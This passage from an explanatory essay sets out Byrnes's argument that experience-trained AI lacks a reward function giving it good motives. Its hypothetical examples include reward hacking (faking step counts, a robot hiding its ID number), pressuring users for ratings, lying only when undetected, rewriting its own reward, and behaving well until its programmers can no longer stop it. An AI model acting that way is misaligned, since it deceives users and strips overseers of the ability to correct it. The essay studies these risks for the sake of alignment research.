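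Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but argues that nobody knows how to write a reward function that would give it good motives. If the reward counts a user's steps, the machine could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the machine could pressure the user into giving good ratings. The delivery robot could reduce complaints by covering its identification number.

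Adjusting the weights doesn't help if a capable machine can exploit every version of the formula. Byrnes compares a reward function with 100 adjustable weights to a snake pit with 100 dimensions. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he uses a penalty for lying as an example of the problem. The program can apply the penalty only when it detects a lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

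He also describes a problem that even a perfect reward function would have. A machine that plans ahead judges its plans by a learned value function, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. The learned value can differ from the real reward in situations the machine has never experienced. For example, some people refuse an addictive drug that would feel rewarding because they have learned to see addiction as bad, and some of them take medicine that blocks the drug's effect. The equivalent for a machine would be changing its own reward function, which its engineers would probably not want. LeCun's hard-wired costs have the same weakness, because a learned component predicts them.

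Silver and Sutton propose correcting rewards step by step, much like the trial and error that engineers already use. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will for some time. He expects it to fail once a machine can predict that its programmers would intervene and can plan around them, for instance by behaving well until they can no longer stop it.

Using measured consequences such as wet parcels and complaints would probably improve the reward function for today's delivery robots, as long as people check how the robots achieve their scores. If a robot covers up its number, someone can uncover the number and add a penalty for hiding it. Silver and Sutton offer no comparable safeguard for a machine that could hide what it was doing.

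Byrnes's reply shows that their sketch leaves the central problem open. It doesn't prove that every such machine would be dangerous, because he reasons from how the algorithms work and can't test machines that don't exist yet. His argument also covers only machines that learn mainly by reinforcement. He considers the language models of 2025 a different case because they learn much of their behaviour from human writing, so his argument applies less directly to a robot dog controlled by a language model.

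Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he points to human social instincts, which seem to show that a built-in reward function can produce concern for others, at least in some people some of the time. He has spent years studying how the brain does this and has some hypotheses, but nothing yet that an engineer could program into a robot.
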